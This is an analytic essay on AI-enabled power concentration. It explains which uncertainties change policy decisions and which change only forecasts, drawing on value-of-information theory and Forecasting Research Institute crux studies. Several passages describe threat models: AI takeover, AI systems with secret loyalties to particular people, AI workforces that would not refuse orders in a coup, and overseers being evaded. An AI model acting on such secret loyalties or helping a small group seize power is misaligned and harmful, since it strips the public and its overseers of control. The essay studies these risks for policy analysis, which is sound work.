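# Which uncertainties about AI power concentration change decisions, and which change only the probability

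## What is being decided, and what is a crux?

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that AI lets a small group gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. Few people study it full time. Those who do disagree about how likely it is and about what to do, and people who disagree on one question may agree on the other.

One person might put the chance of such an outcome at 5% and another at 40%, yet both might want a law requiring independent audits of advanced AI models, to check that nobody has trained them to secretly serve a particular person. Both think the audits cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, even at 5%. Settling their disagreement would be a real advance in knowledge, but it wouldn't change the audit law they want. Two other people might agree on 15%. One wants the government to merge the leading companies' work into a single national project,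 because she expects public supervision to lower the risk to 8%. The other would campaign against the merger because he thinks whoever ran the project would be the person most likely to abuse it, and he expects the risk to rise to 25%. They agree on the current risk but disagree on policy because they expect the merger to change that risk in opposite directions.

The figures are invented, but something close to the first pattern has happened in public. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a decade. The same month, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual effects like those of earlier inventions. That November, members of the two camps jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They found that they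 could all support transparency rules for AI developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track the technology. The example is imperfect because their near-term expectations were already fairly close and they were discussing AI policy in general. Still, it shows that people with very different forecasts can support the same policies.

### The outcome and the routes to it

Some of the gap between 5% and 40% may come from differing definitions. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case as one in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a few to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement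 becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. A junta that took over one country with AI's help and fell five years later would not meet all three. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a forecaster who writes as nonplus (2026) gives about 23% for a future that fewer than 25 people control. An entrenched oligarchy of four hundred families would meet Stead and Hobbs's conditions but would not count toward that forecast.

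The 23% also assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who doubts either assumption could give a much lower unconditional figure without disagreeing with nonplus. A headline probability is a single estimate of this kind, of how likely the bad outcome is regardless of what anyone does about it.

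A related danger is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control themselves, rather than the people directing them. 80,000 Hours treats the two dangers separately for convenience but acknowledges that many scenarios would involve some of both. It describes three routes to power concentration by humans.

A power grab here means a deliberate seizure of power by illegitimate means, with the help of AI. Coups have always needed people, though sometimes very few. 80,000 Hours cites one in Ghana in 1981 that ten soldiers carried out. A force that small succeeds only if the rest of the army doesn't resist, and a government normally depends on thousands of soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. AI workers in those jobs might not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal to an institution's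 leaders personally, secret loyalties that are hard for outsiders to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the most useful capabilities.

Economic forces could lead to a similar outcome without a coup. About half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and a government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would have less to gain from keeping citizens healthy, educated and content. Elections might continue while a handful of people made the important decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone seeking power, as organizations that keep relying on humans lose out to competitors that don't. That scenario can end with AI systems in charge and every human powerless, so it only partly overlaps with AI-enabled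 power concentration.

The remaining route is that people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate against it. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do, events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and the AI advisers people come to rely on may be biased towards the firms that built them. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied route and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration alone. But it could prevent the resistance that would otherwise stop a coup or a monopoly. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most.

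### The choices and who makes them

Much of the strategic argument concerns four choices. The largest in scale is whether to replace competing developers of the most advanced AI with a centralized project, meaning a single government-backed effort. Some people already call for one, either within a country or between countries. Legislators and heads of government would have to create it, though company leaders could invite or fight the merger.

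Company leaders decide for each model whether to make its weights, the parameters it learns in training, open or closed. If a company releases the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. If it keeps them closed, customers use the model on the company's terms. Legislators can take this choice away from companies by forbidding or requiring release.

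Another decision, mainly for legislators and the executive, is how much government oversight AI companies should have. The United States has recently been near the low end. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a commitment that they described as "morally binding". The commentator Görgen (2026) reports with some dismay in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. An agency that could inspect laboratories and block a model would be near the high end.

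Everybody faces a choice between acting now and waiting for better information, and it arises within each of the other three choices. Longview Philanthropy, which directs money from large donors, chose to act now. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications until 2 July 2026 in twelve priority areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but it advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because a clumsy effort could backfire, for instance by giving ideas to people who want power. Researchers choose which questions to study, and so influence which answers legislators, executives and funders will have when they make their own decisions.

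### Cruxes and crucial considerations

"Crux" in this sense comes from double crux, a method for having better arguments used by instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien wrote it up in 2016. Suppose two people disagree about a claim A, such as that middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for another claim, B, on which they also disagree, and where either of them would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. B is a better thing to argue about because someone could check whether it is true.

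In the later version of *Double Crux* that he wrote for CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, such as that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. They don't need to have agreed on whether uniforms prevent bullying. Sabien concedes that the method has not been formally studied, so its value here is as a vocabulary. Some opinions also depend on more than one claim. CFAR allows for a person who has eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough, so that no single answer is decisive.

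CFAR recommends its double crux technique for two people who are 60% and 90% sure of the same thing, as well as for people who contradict each other. It also advises participants to argue about actions where they can, because "we should do X before Y" is easier to evaluate than a general claim about which is better. A crux is therefore an open question whose answer would change someone's view, which may be a probability or a plan. Two researchers who say they have found "the crux" of the debate about AI and power may have found different kinds of question.

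The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls a consideration crucial if it would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach about where to direct our efforts. In his example, a hiker with a map and a compass is working out how much water to pour away to lighten her load when she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. Her calculations about the water may be correct, but she no longer knows whether she is walking towards her destination. Unlike a crux, a crucial consideration doesn't have to be something people are arguing about, and it may be something neither side has thought of.

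Bostrom also asks about the "sign" of things that people might try to influence, meaning whether we want more or less of them. The sign of an action is whether it does more good than harm, and a crux flips the sign when its answer changes which is greater. One example from Bostrom's list is how far ahead of its nearest rival the team that builds the first successful advanced AI should be. His best guess was many years, so that the team could slow down near the end and add safety measures. 80,000 Hours treats a large lead as one of the main ways in which a single company could come to dominate everyone else, though it grants that a developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. The two positions share most of their premises but differ on how much weight to give an accident with AI compared with the abuse of AI by its owners. A person who changed her mind about that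 could go from helping the leader to helping its rivals.

New arguments can reverse a decision more than once. Bostrom illustrates this with a "deliberation ladder" about funding nanotechnology. We should fund it for its benefits in medicine and clean energy, but then we notice that terrorists could make weapons with it, so we should not. Then we should after all, because irresponsible people will develop it if responsible people abstain, until we notice that the responsible people are already ahead and need the time to prepare. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the ladder ends where we stop adding arguments. He advises changing one's plans by less than the latest argument seems to justify, since another may follow. The same caution applies to anyone who believes they have found the one question that determines what policy towards AI companies should be.

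### Cruxes for a number and cruxes for a decision

A crux is probability-relevant if its answer would change the headline probability, and decision-relevant if its answer would change which of a given set of options a given decision-maker should choose. A crux can be one or both.

Consider autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, of a 30% chance that some G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. Anyone who fears an automated military coup should raise their estimate if that happens and lower it if it does not. Now imagine legislators who must decide whether military AI has to obey the law in preference to the personal orders of an official. They have good reason to pass the rule either way. If the weapons arrive, it guards against a coup, and if they never do, it binds almost nobody. (If the bill used up political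 support that the legislators needed for something else, the case would be less clean, and the forecast might start to matter.)

New evidence can also change a decision without changing the overall probability. Suppose a forecaster's 15% consists of ten points for power grabs by company executives and five for power grabs by government officials, and new evidence persuades her to swap the two figures. Her total is still 15%, but she may have to change her mind about a bill that puts AI companies under closer government control, because, as 80,000 Hours warns, such oversight can make a grab by a company harder and a grab by officials easier. A survey that asked only for her total before and after would miss this change.

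The definition specifies a "given decision-maker" and "given options" because an uncertainty can be a crux for one decision and not for another. For the legislator voting on that bill, the vote may depend entirely on whether executives or officials pose the greater danger. A funder deciding whether to pay for better methods of detecting secret loyalties in AI models doesn't need to answer that question, since the methods would help to expose a model loyal to a president as well as one loyal to a chief executive. The grant might instead depend on whether there are enough capable people to spend the money well, in a field where 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen. The answer to that might have no bearing on the legislator's vote.

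The available options can change even while the decision-maker and the evidence stay the same. If a legislature must choose between leaving AI companies alone and handing control of them to an agency under the president, it needs to know whether the companies or the president would be more dangerous. For capabilities too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing access among several trusted parties, including Congress and outside auditors, so that nobody has much stronger AI than everyone else. A legislator offered a proposal like this might prefer it whichever group was more dangerous, so that question would no longer affect her vote.

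## How can an answer move the probability and be worth nothing?

Since the 1960s, decision analysts have been able to measure how much an uncertainty matters to a choice. Their measure, the value of information, is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do if she learns the answer before choosing than if she chooses now. Some forecasters use the same name for information gain, which is how much they expect an answer to reduce their uncertainty about an outcome. The two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders, as an invented example shows.

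A legislature must either let many AI developers compete or merge their work into one centralized project. With many developers, the legislators estimate a 10% chance of AI-enabled power concentration and a 20% chance of AI takeover. They think one project would be more careful, lowering the chance of takeover to 15%, but would put more power in fewer hands, raising the chance of concentration to 20%. The two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the chance that either happens is 30% with many developers and 35% with one project. The legislators consider the outcomes equally bad, so on these numbers they should keep many developers.

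They have two open questions. Crux A is whether AI progress will be fast or slow, which they consider equally likely. If it is fast, every figure rises by half, and if it is slow, every figure halves. Crux B is whether courts, auditors and the legislature itself could restrain the people running a single project, and they give that even odds too. If the checks would hold, the chance of concentration under one project is 8% and the total is 23%. If they would fail, it is 32% and the total is 47%. Crux B doesn't affect the risk with many developers.

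| What the legislators know | Many developers | One project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 30% | 35% | Many developers |
| A: progress is fast | 45% | 52.5% | Many developers |
| A: progress is slow | 15% | 17.5% | Many developers |
| B: checks would hold | 30% | 23% | One project |
| B: checks would fail | 30% | 47% | Many developers |

### What an answer is worth to the person choosing

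The standard formula goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decisions, to which Falcy (2021), in *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, credits it. Write $U(a,\theta)$ for how good things will be if the decision-maker takes action $a$ and the answer to her question turns out to be $\theta$. The value of perfect information is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

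In the first term, she learns $\theta$ and then picks the best action for it, and the formula averages over the answers she might get. In the second, she has to pick one action for all the answers. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* used the difference between the two terms to calculate how much a construction firm should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own.

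The legislators' best action is the one with the lowest total risk of catastrophe. If they choose now, they keep many developers and face a 30% risk. If they learn crux A first, they keep many developers whatever the answer, and the risk is 45% half the time and 15% half the time. That averages 30%, so the answer is worth nothing. If they learn crux B first, they switch to one project when the checks would hold, which lowers the risk to 23%, and keep many developers when the checks would fail, which leaves it at 30%. That averages 26.5%, so the answer is worth 3.5 percentage points.

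The value of learning crux A is exactly zero, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the same action is best for every $\theta$, the two terms of the formula are equal. The same is true of anything that multiplies the risk under every policy by the same factor, because it can't change which policy has the lower total. Learning crux A in addition to crux B would add nothing either, because the legislators would still want one project if the checks would hold and many developers if they wouldn't.

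An answer can also be worth little because it would rarely change the choice, or because changing the choice would make little difference. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that the measures then used in medicine captured only how likely a decision was to change. Their follow-up, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), splits the value of perfect information into the probability that the answer changes the choice and the average loss, when it does, from having chosen without it. For crux B, these are 50% and 7 points (30% minus 23%), which gives a value of 3.5 points.

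Felli and Hazen reexamined a published analysis of treatments for a type of throat cancer. The best plan, surgery followed by radiation, gave patients an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had varied their assumptions one or two at a time and concluded that the choice of treatment was sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen calculated that knowing any one of the five exactly would be worth no more than about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable unknown, the chance that radiation alone would leave a patient free of disease, was not among the five. These results depend on probability distributions that Felli and Hazen had to infer from the ranges in the earlier article. Even so, they suggest that an assumption isn't necessarily worth investigating just because changing it can change the conclusion.

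What is worth learning also depends on what the decision-maker values. Falcy compared ways of choosing research priorities for a population of steelhead trout that people fish. In a purely biological analysis of what most affects the population's growth, survival in each of the first three years of life was equally important. When Falcy added different assumptions about how managers valued a larger catch against the risk of a shrinking population, the three were no longer equal. Which one came first depended on those assumptions and on how much the managers already knew.

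Adding an option can create or remove the value of an answer, so *Revelation Control* (2026), a mathematical paper on when to acquire information, measures that value only for a given set of actions. Suppose the legislators could also impose a moratorium that removed both dangers but had drawbacks they considered as bad as a 35% risk of catastrophe. They wouldn't choose it today, since having many developers carries a risk of only 30%. But if they learned that progress would be fast, they would prefer the moratorium to a 45% risk, so crux A would now be worth 5 points, more than crux B.

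### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

The value of information in the formula is never negative. The best-known proof is in the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s without publishing it, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in an article Hosiasson published in 1931.

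The argument is short. Suppose that a decision-maker can learn something for free before she acts. Whatever she learns, she could ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, in which case she does exactly as well on average as if she had never asked. If some answer makes another action look better, she can switch, and she expects to gain by it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, writes the same thing as an inequality. Let $g(k,j)$ be the probability of answer $k$ times the expected value of action $j$ given that answer. Then

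$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

On the left she picks the best action for each answer, and on the right she must pick one action for all answers. Skyrms finds that, with two possible answers, the gain is zero only if she is already certain which answer she'll get or would take the same action after either one. Crux A meets the second condition.

Skyrms states the proof's assumptions carefully. The inquiry must be free, and waiting for the result must have no downside. The inquiry must also not change the thing under study. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film, uses up the match. Finally, the decision-maker must expect to reason correctly from what she learns and to act on it. A prisoner who knows that his captor is about to make him believe the opposite of every experimental result would do better not to look. Because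 of these assumptions, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, calls the general conclusion "clearly false".

Some of these conditions could easily fail when the subject is power. A detailed public study of how the head of a national AI project might escape his overseers could help the legislators choose, but it could also help him escape, much as Costello's test used up the match. The condition about reasoning also fails if legislators expect to misread a study, or to cite it selectively for a decision they have already made. Good also considers only a lone decision-maker, whereas *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* notes that competitors are part of a decision-maker's environment and may change their behaviour because of what she investigates. A rival government that heard about a serious inquiry into a centralized project might start its own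 project before the inquiry finished.

None of this makes crux A worth studying. If an answer wouldn't change the choice, it is worth nothing even when it is free, and a study with side effects can leave us worse off.

### What the forecaster gains

Forecasters, by contrast, want to follow the questions whose answers will sharpen their predictions. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measure how much an answer would help using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. They call the result "value of information", but in the terms used here it is information gain.

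Let $p$ be the forecast before an answer and $p'$ the forecast after it. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the divergence is

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = p' \log_2 \frac{p'}{p} + (1-p') \log_2 \frac{1-p'}{1-p},$$

and the information gain is its average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the fall of a fair coin.

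The legislators' forecast is 30%, assuming that many developers go on competing. If progress is fast, the forecast rises to 45% and the divergence is 0.072 bits. If progress is slow, it falls to 15% and the divergence is 0.088 bits. The average is 0.08 bits. The most that any answer could provide is 0.88 bits, the total uncertainty (entropy) of a 30% forecast, so the question of how fast progress is (crux A) provides 9% of the maximum. Crux B provides none because it leaves the forecast at 30%.

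McCaslin and colleagues divide by the maximum to compare people who start with very different forecasts. They imagine a man who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. If his beliefs are coherent, he can expect at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that would raise his estimate to 0.1%. Almost nothing he could hear would count for much in bits, but a question can still be informative for him as a share of his own maximum. The division only changes the scale, so it can't turn the zero for crux B into a positive number or make the 9% for crux A a reason to do anything differently.

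Information gain equals the value of information in one special case. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that the two are equal if the "decision" is to announce a probability and the penalty is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For somebody whose job is to announce good probabilities, crux A is therefore worth 0.08 bits and crux B, on this forecast, is worth nothing. The forecaster's ranking becomes misleading when somebody else reads it as advice about which questions a legislature should try to settle.

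That ranking can be arbitrarily wrong. Tuisov's proof uses a person who must guess two independent facts. The first is as uncertain as a coin toss, but the penalty for a wrong guess is tiny, say 0.01. The second is fairly predictable, with perhaps a 10% chance that her best guess is wrong, but the penalty is much larger, say 1. Learning the first fact gives her a full bit of information and reduces her expected penalty by 0.005. Learning the second gives her only 0.47 bits but reduces her expected penalty by 0.1, twenty times as much. By shrinking the first penalty further, Tuisov can make the more informative answer worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the other.

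Crux A can have value for other decisions, even though it has none for the choice between many developers and one project. A legislator who came to think the risk from AI was 45% rather than 15% might give the subject more of her time, and a funder might move money to it from other causes.

### Answers that may be wrong

Nobody is going to tell the legislators for certain whether checks on a national AI project would hold. They might commission a study of how well legislatures have supervised secret programmes in the past, or run an exercise in which experienced officials try to defeat the proposed safeguards. In health research, where these calculations are common, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* separates the benefit of learning an unknown exactly from the benefit of collecting a specific set of data about it. The second is the value of imperfect information.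 For a result $y$ that is only evidence about $\theta$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid y]\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

Suppose that a test of crux B is right 80% of the time, whether or not the checks would hold. Since the legislators start at even odds, they expect a favourable result half the time. After a favourable result, they are 80% confident that the checks would hold, so the risk under one project becomes 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 47%, or 27.8%. That is slightly below the 30% risk with many developers, so they switch to one project. After an unfavourable result, the risk under one project is 42.2%, so they keep many developers. Their average risk is then 28.9%, which makes the test worth 1.1 points. Although only a fifth of its results are wrong, the test is worth less than a third as much as a perfect answer.

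A favourable result is less persuasive when the test is less accurate. At 75% accuracy, it brings the risk of one project down to 29%, and the test is worth half a point. At about 71%, it brings the risk down to 30%, the same as with many developers. Below that, the legislators would keep many developers even after a favourable result, so the test is worth nothing. A test that is right 65% of the time should still move their confidence in the checks from 50% to 65% or 35%, but it shouldn't change their vote.

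The minimum accuracy depends on the break-even point, the confidence in the checks at which the two policies are equally good, which here is 17/24, or about 71%. The two numbers are equal because the legislators start at even odds. If they began 65% confident that the checks would hold, they would still prefer many developers, but a test with 57% accuracy could change their choice. If they began at 20%, they would need a test with 91% accuracy.

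Perfect knowledge of crux B is worth most to the person closest to changing her choice, who may not be the person least sure about the crux. It is worth about 5 points to someone at 71%, the break-even point, where the two policies look equally good, but only 3.5 points to someone at 50%. It is worth less than one point to someone at 10% or 95%, because she is probably already choosing the right policy.

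The figure of 71% applies to a single test. Two tests that are each right 70% of the time would be worthless separately. If their errors are independent and both results are favourable, though, the legislators' confidence rises to 84% and the risk under one project falls below 27%. This happens 29% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.95 of a point, nearly as much as the single test with 80% accuracy. Tuisov warns of the same problem in computer search, where a step may be worth nothing if one stops right after it but may open the way to something valuable. A funder who turned down every weak study of institutional checks because none could settle the question alone might be making that mistake. (Independence is a lot to ask of two studies that draw on the same handful of historical cases.)

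### One forecast for each policy

Crux B didn't change the 30% because that figure applied to a future with many developers. Most headline probabilities don't specify a policy, so a forecaster asked for the chance of a catastrophe has to guess what the legislature will do and average over the possible policies. With even odds on each policy, her headline probability is 32.5%. It falls to 26.5% if she learns the checks would hold and rises to 38.5% if they wouldn't.

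So the information gain from crux B depends on what the forecaster expects politicians to do. The next table shows the gain for three expectations, assuming neither answer to crux B would affect the legislature's choice.

| What the forecaster expects | Headline probability | Information gain, crux A | Information gain, crux B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly many developers | 30% | 0.080 bits | 0 |
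| Either policy, at even odds | 32.5% | 0.090 bits | 0.012 bits |
| Certainly one project | 35% | 0.100 bits | 0.046 bits |

Crux A ranks first in every row, even though it is worth nothing to the legislators and crux B is worth 3.5 points. Two forecasters could agree on every number in the example and still report different information gains for crux B because one of them follows politics more closely. They would disagree about the legislature, which the legislators themselves don't need to forecast.

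Tuisov proves that an answer carrying little information can't have much decision value. If $L$ is the largest possible loss and $I$ is the information in nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats), the value is at most $L\sqrt{I/2}$, which is zero when $I$ is zero. This is consistent with the top row, where crux B carries no information about the 30% but is worth 3.5 points. In the theorem, $I$ must measure information about everything that determines the loss, under each action the decision-maker might take, and the 30% covers only one of the legislators' two actions. Measured against everything they need to know, including whether checks on one project would hold, the test with 80% accuracy carries 0.28 bits. The theorem then limits its value to about 7.5 points, and its true value is 1.1.

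Legislators can avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast under each policy. If a forecaster reports 30% for many developers and 35% for one project, and says how each would change with the answer to crux B, the legislators can calculate the value of settling it. A crux that moves both forecasts together is probably like A, but one that moves them apart, and especially one that reverses their order, may be worth paying to settle.

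Epidemiologists faced a real case of this during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when people argued intensely over how widely the models' projected case numbers differed. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, found that 50 of 55 published models had projected caseloads. They rebuilt 37 of the models and ran each with five possible interventions. Without any intervention, the projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases in a population of 10,000. Yet reducing transmission at funerals ranked as the best intervention in 22 of the 37 models, and as first or second in 29.

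Li and colleagues then calculated that knowing which model was right when choosing the intervention would reduce the number of cases by 11%. Knowing only the correct structure, meaning whether a model should treat hospitals and funerals as separate places of infection, would achieve 82% of that reduction. Knowing only whether the outbreak would be small or large, which was the subject of the public argument, would achieve just 12% of it.

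The comparison with AI has limits. Ebola researchers had working models with explicit interventions, and nobody has anything similar for the concentration of power. Li and colleagues also assumed that each measure would change its target by the same 30%, and ignored the cost. When they let the reduction in community transmission reach 50% and held the other measures at 30%, reducing community transmission became the best choice in 32 of the 37 models. How well an intervention works could therefore reverse the advice, while the size of the outbreak mostly didn't. Crux B is also about effectiveness, specifically how well the safeguards on one project would work.

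Forecasts for each policy can still mislead if forecasters treat the policy as evidence about the circumstances in which it was adopted. Governments might be most likely to create a centralized AI project during a war or just after an AI disaster. A forecaster who hears "given that there is one project" may imagine those circumstances and answer 50%, even if she thinks that merging the developers in peacetime would make things safer. Her 50% could be a good conditional probability, but legislators can't use it to estimate the effect of their vote.

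The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, which Skyrms uses to show where Good's theorem fails. A psychological test has predicted whether you will take only a closed box or also take a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. The experimenter has already put a million dollars in the closed box if the test predicted you would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. Someone who judges an action by what it is evidence for will take only the closed box, although leaving the thousand dollars behind can't change what the closed box contains. Skyrms points out that the same person would turn down a free look inside the closed box, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both would be evidence that the closed one was empty.

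Few legislators will face a choice like that, but the wording of a forecasting question can create the same confusion between what a policy causes and what it is a sign of. A better question holds the circumstances fixed. For example, a forecaster could suppose that the merger bill comes to a vote next month, in the world as it is, and passes or fails by one vote, and then give a probability under each result.

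## What have forecasters' rankings of cruxes measured?

Numerical rankings of cruxes about AI risk began with two overlapping projects at the Forecasting Research Institute. In both, researchers measured how much the answer to a question would change a forecast (information gain), not how useful it would be to someone choosing a policy. The forecasts were about human extinction or the collapse of civilization, not AI-enabled power concentration, although a few of the questions come close to that topic.

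### Looking for informative questions

In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of short-term prediction. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then looked for events that would greatly change that probability and were at least 10% likely to happen by some earlier date. Each interview took about an hour and produced a "conditional tree", a chain of warning signs, each with a revised probability of extinction. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

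Staff then rewrote the warning signs as 75 forecasting questions, most with exact criteria for a yes. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers based a shortlist partly on these quick judgments. The same eight later spent about twenty minutes on each of thirteen of the project's questions. They estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely extinction would be if it was. Eleven experts made the same estimates for three or six questions each.

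For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the prediction websites Metaculus and Manifold, including one about language models and chess that scored 0.00%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). McCaslin and colleagues concede that the interview questions' advantage is unsurprising, since the websites' questions weren't chosen to be informative.

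The table gives some of the scores as percentages of the most that any answer could tell the forecaster about extinction.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.55% | 1.26% |
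| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes a version of the Turing test (a popular question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2050, charitable giving collapses, corruption rises sharply or autocracy spreads | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| By 2030, an AI arms race has no dominant competitor | 0.26% | 0.37% |

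The ranking of the questions is much less certain than their comparison with the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' average scores after correcting for multiple comparisons. To check their first screening, they had also picked two questions at random from its bottom half. One of these, about AI systems that buy things autonomously, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

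McCaslin and colleagues suggest that officials who mainly track capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight, because the experts learned most from direct signs of misaligned or harmful AI. But the superforecasters' second most informative question for 2030 was about revenue. An agency with a limited budget has to choose which warning signs to watch, and information gain is a sensible place to start, though watching for a sign is only useful if the agency would act differently when it appeared.

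### The question nearest to power concentration

The researchers called the question about people being shut out of money and voting an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". A yes requires AI systems in some country to do at least one of five things by 2030:

- keep at least 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long
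- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

For comparison, the researchers note that felons who have lost the vote make up about 2.5% of the voting-age population of the United States.

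Both groups ranked this question first among those for 2030, but the superforecasters' average score of 3.55% came mostly from one person. That forecaster thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25% of the maximum information. The other seven must have averaged only about half a percent. They thought the event far more likely, at 18% on average, but three of them wouldn't have changed their extinction forecast if it happened, and one would have lowered it. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average by arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction among eight hundred. That is reasonable, but it makes the score mainly evidence that such a faction might exist.

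The criteria also leave out who benefits. A president using AI to strike opponents from the electoral roll would count, and so would a bank's faulty fraud detector freezing a million accounts. Someone worried about a power grab would want to know which had happened. The expert who suggested the question had also required that the response to the harm be inadequate. The final criteria dropped this condition, even though whether power has become unchecked depends largely on whether courts and legislatures can reverse abuses.

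Two questions near the bottom of the table may matter more to someone making policy about concentrated power. The arms race question can resolve yes if the United States and China both spend heavily on AI, collaborate less on research, and have economies of similar size. It can also resolve yes if private investment is very high and no technology company is far ahead of the next. Whether such a balance will last could affect the choice between many developers and one project. But a yes would hardly have changed the forecasts of extinction. On average, superforecasters would have multiplied theirs by 1.0, and experts by 1.1. The question about institutions includes a 40% rise in the share of the world's countries, or people, under autocracy. Such a rise is only weak evidence about extinction, but it is part of the harm for anyone worried about the concentration of power.

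### Measuring whether people would agree

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven AI-risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI risk. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments.

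To judge a crux, the researchers needed a measure of expected convergence, which they call the value of discrimination. Suppose that two people, $a$ and $b$, give a catastrophe probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$. Let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their forecasts, taken in both directions because nobody knows who is right, and let $q$ be a compromise between their estimates of how likely a yes is (the geometric mean of their odds). As McCaslin and colleagues define it, the value of discrimination is

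$$D(p_a,p_b)-\Big[q\,D(p_a^{\text{yes}},p_b^{\text{yes}})+(1-q)\,D(p_a^{\text{no}},p_b^{\text{no}})\Big].$$

This is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. Dividing it by $D(p_a,p_b)$ gives the share of the disagreement that the answer is expected to remove. The result can be negative, because some answers would increase the disagreement.

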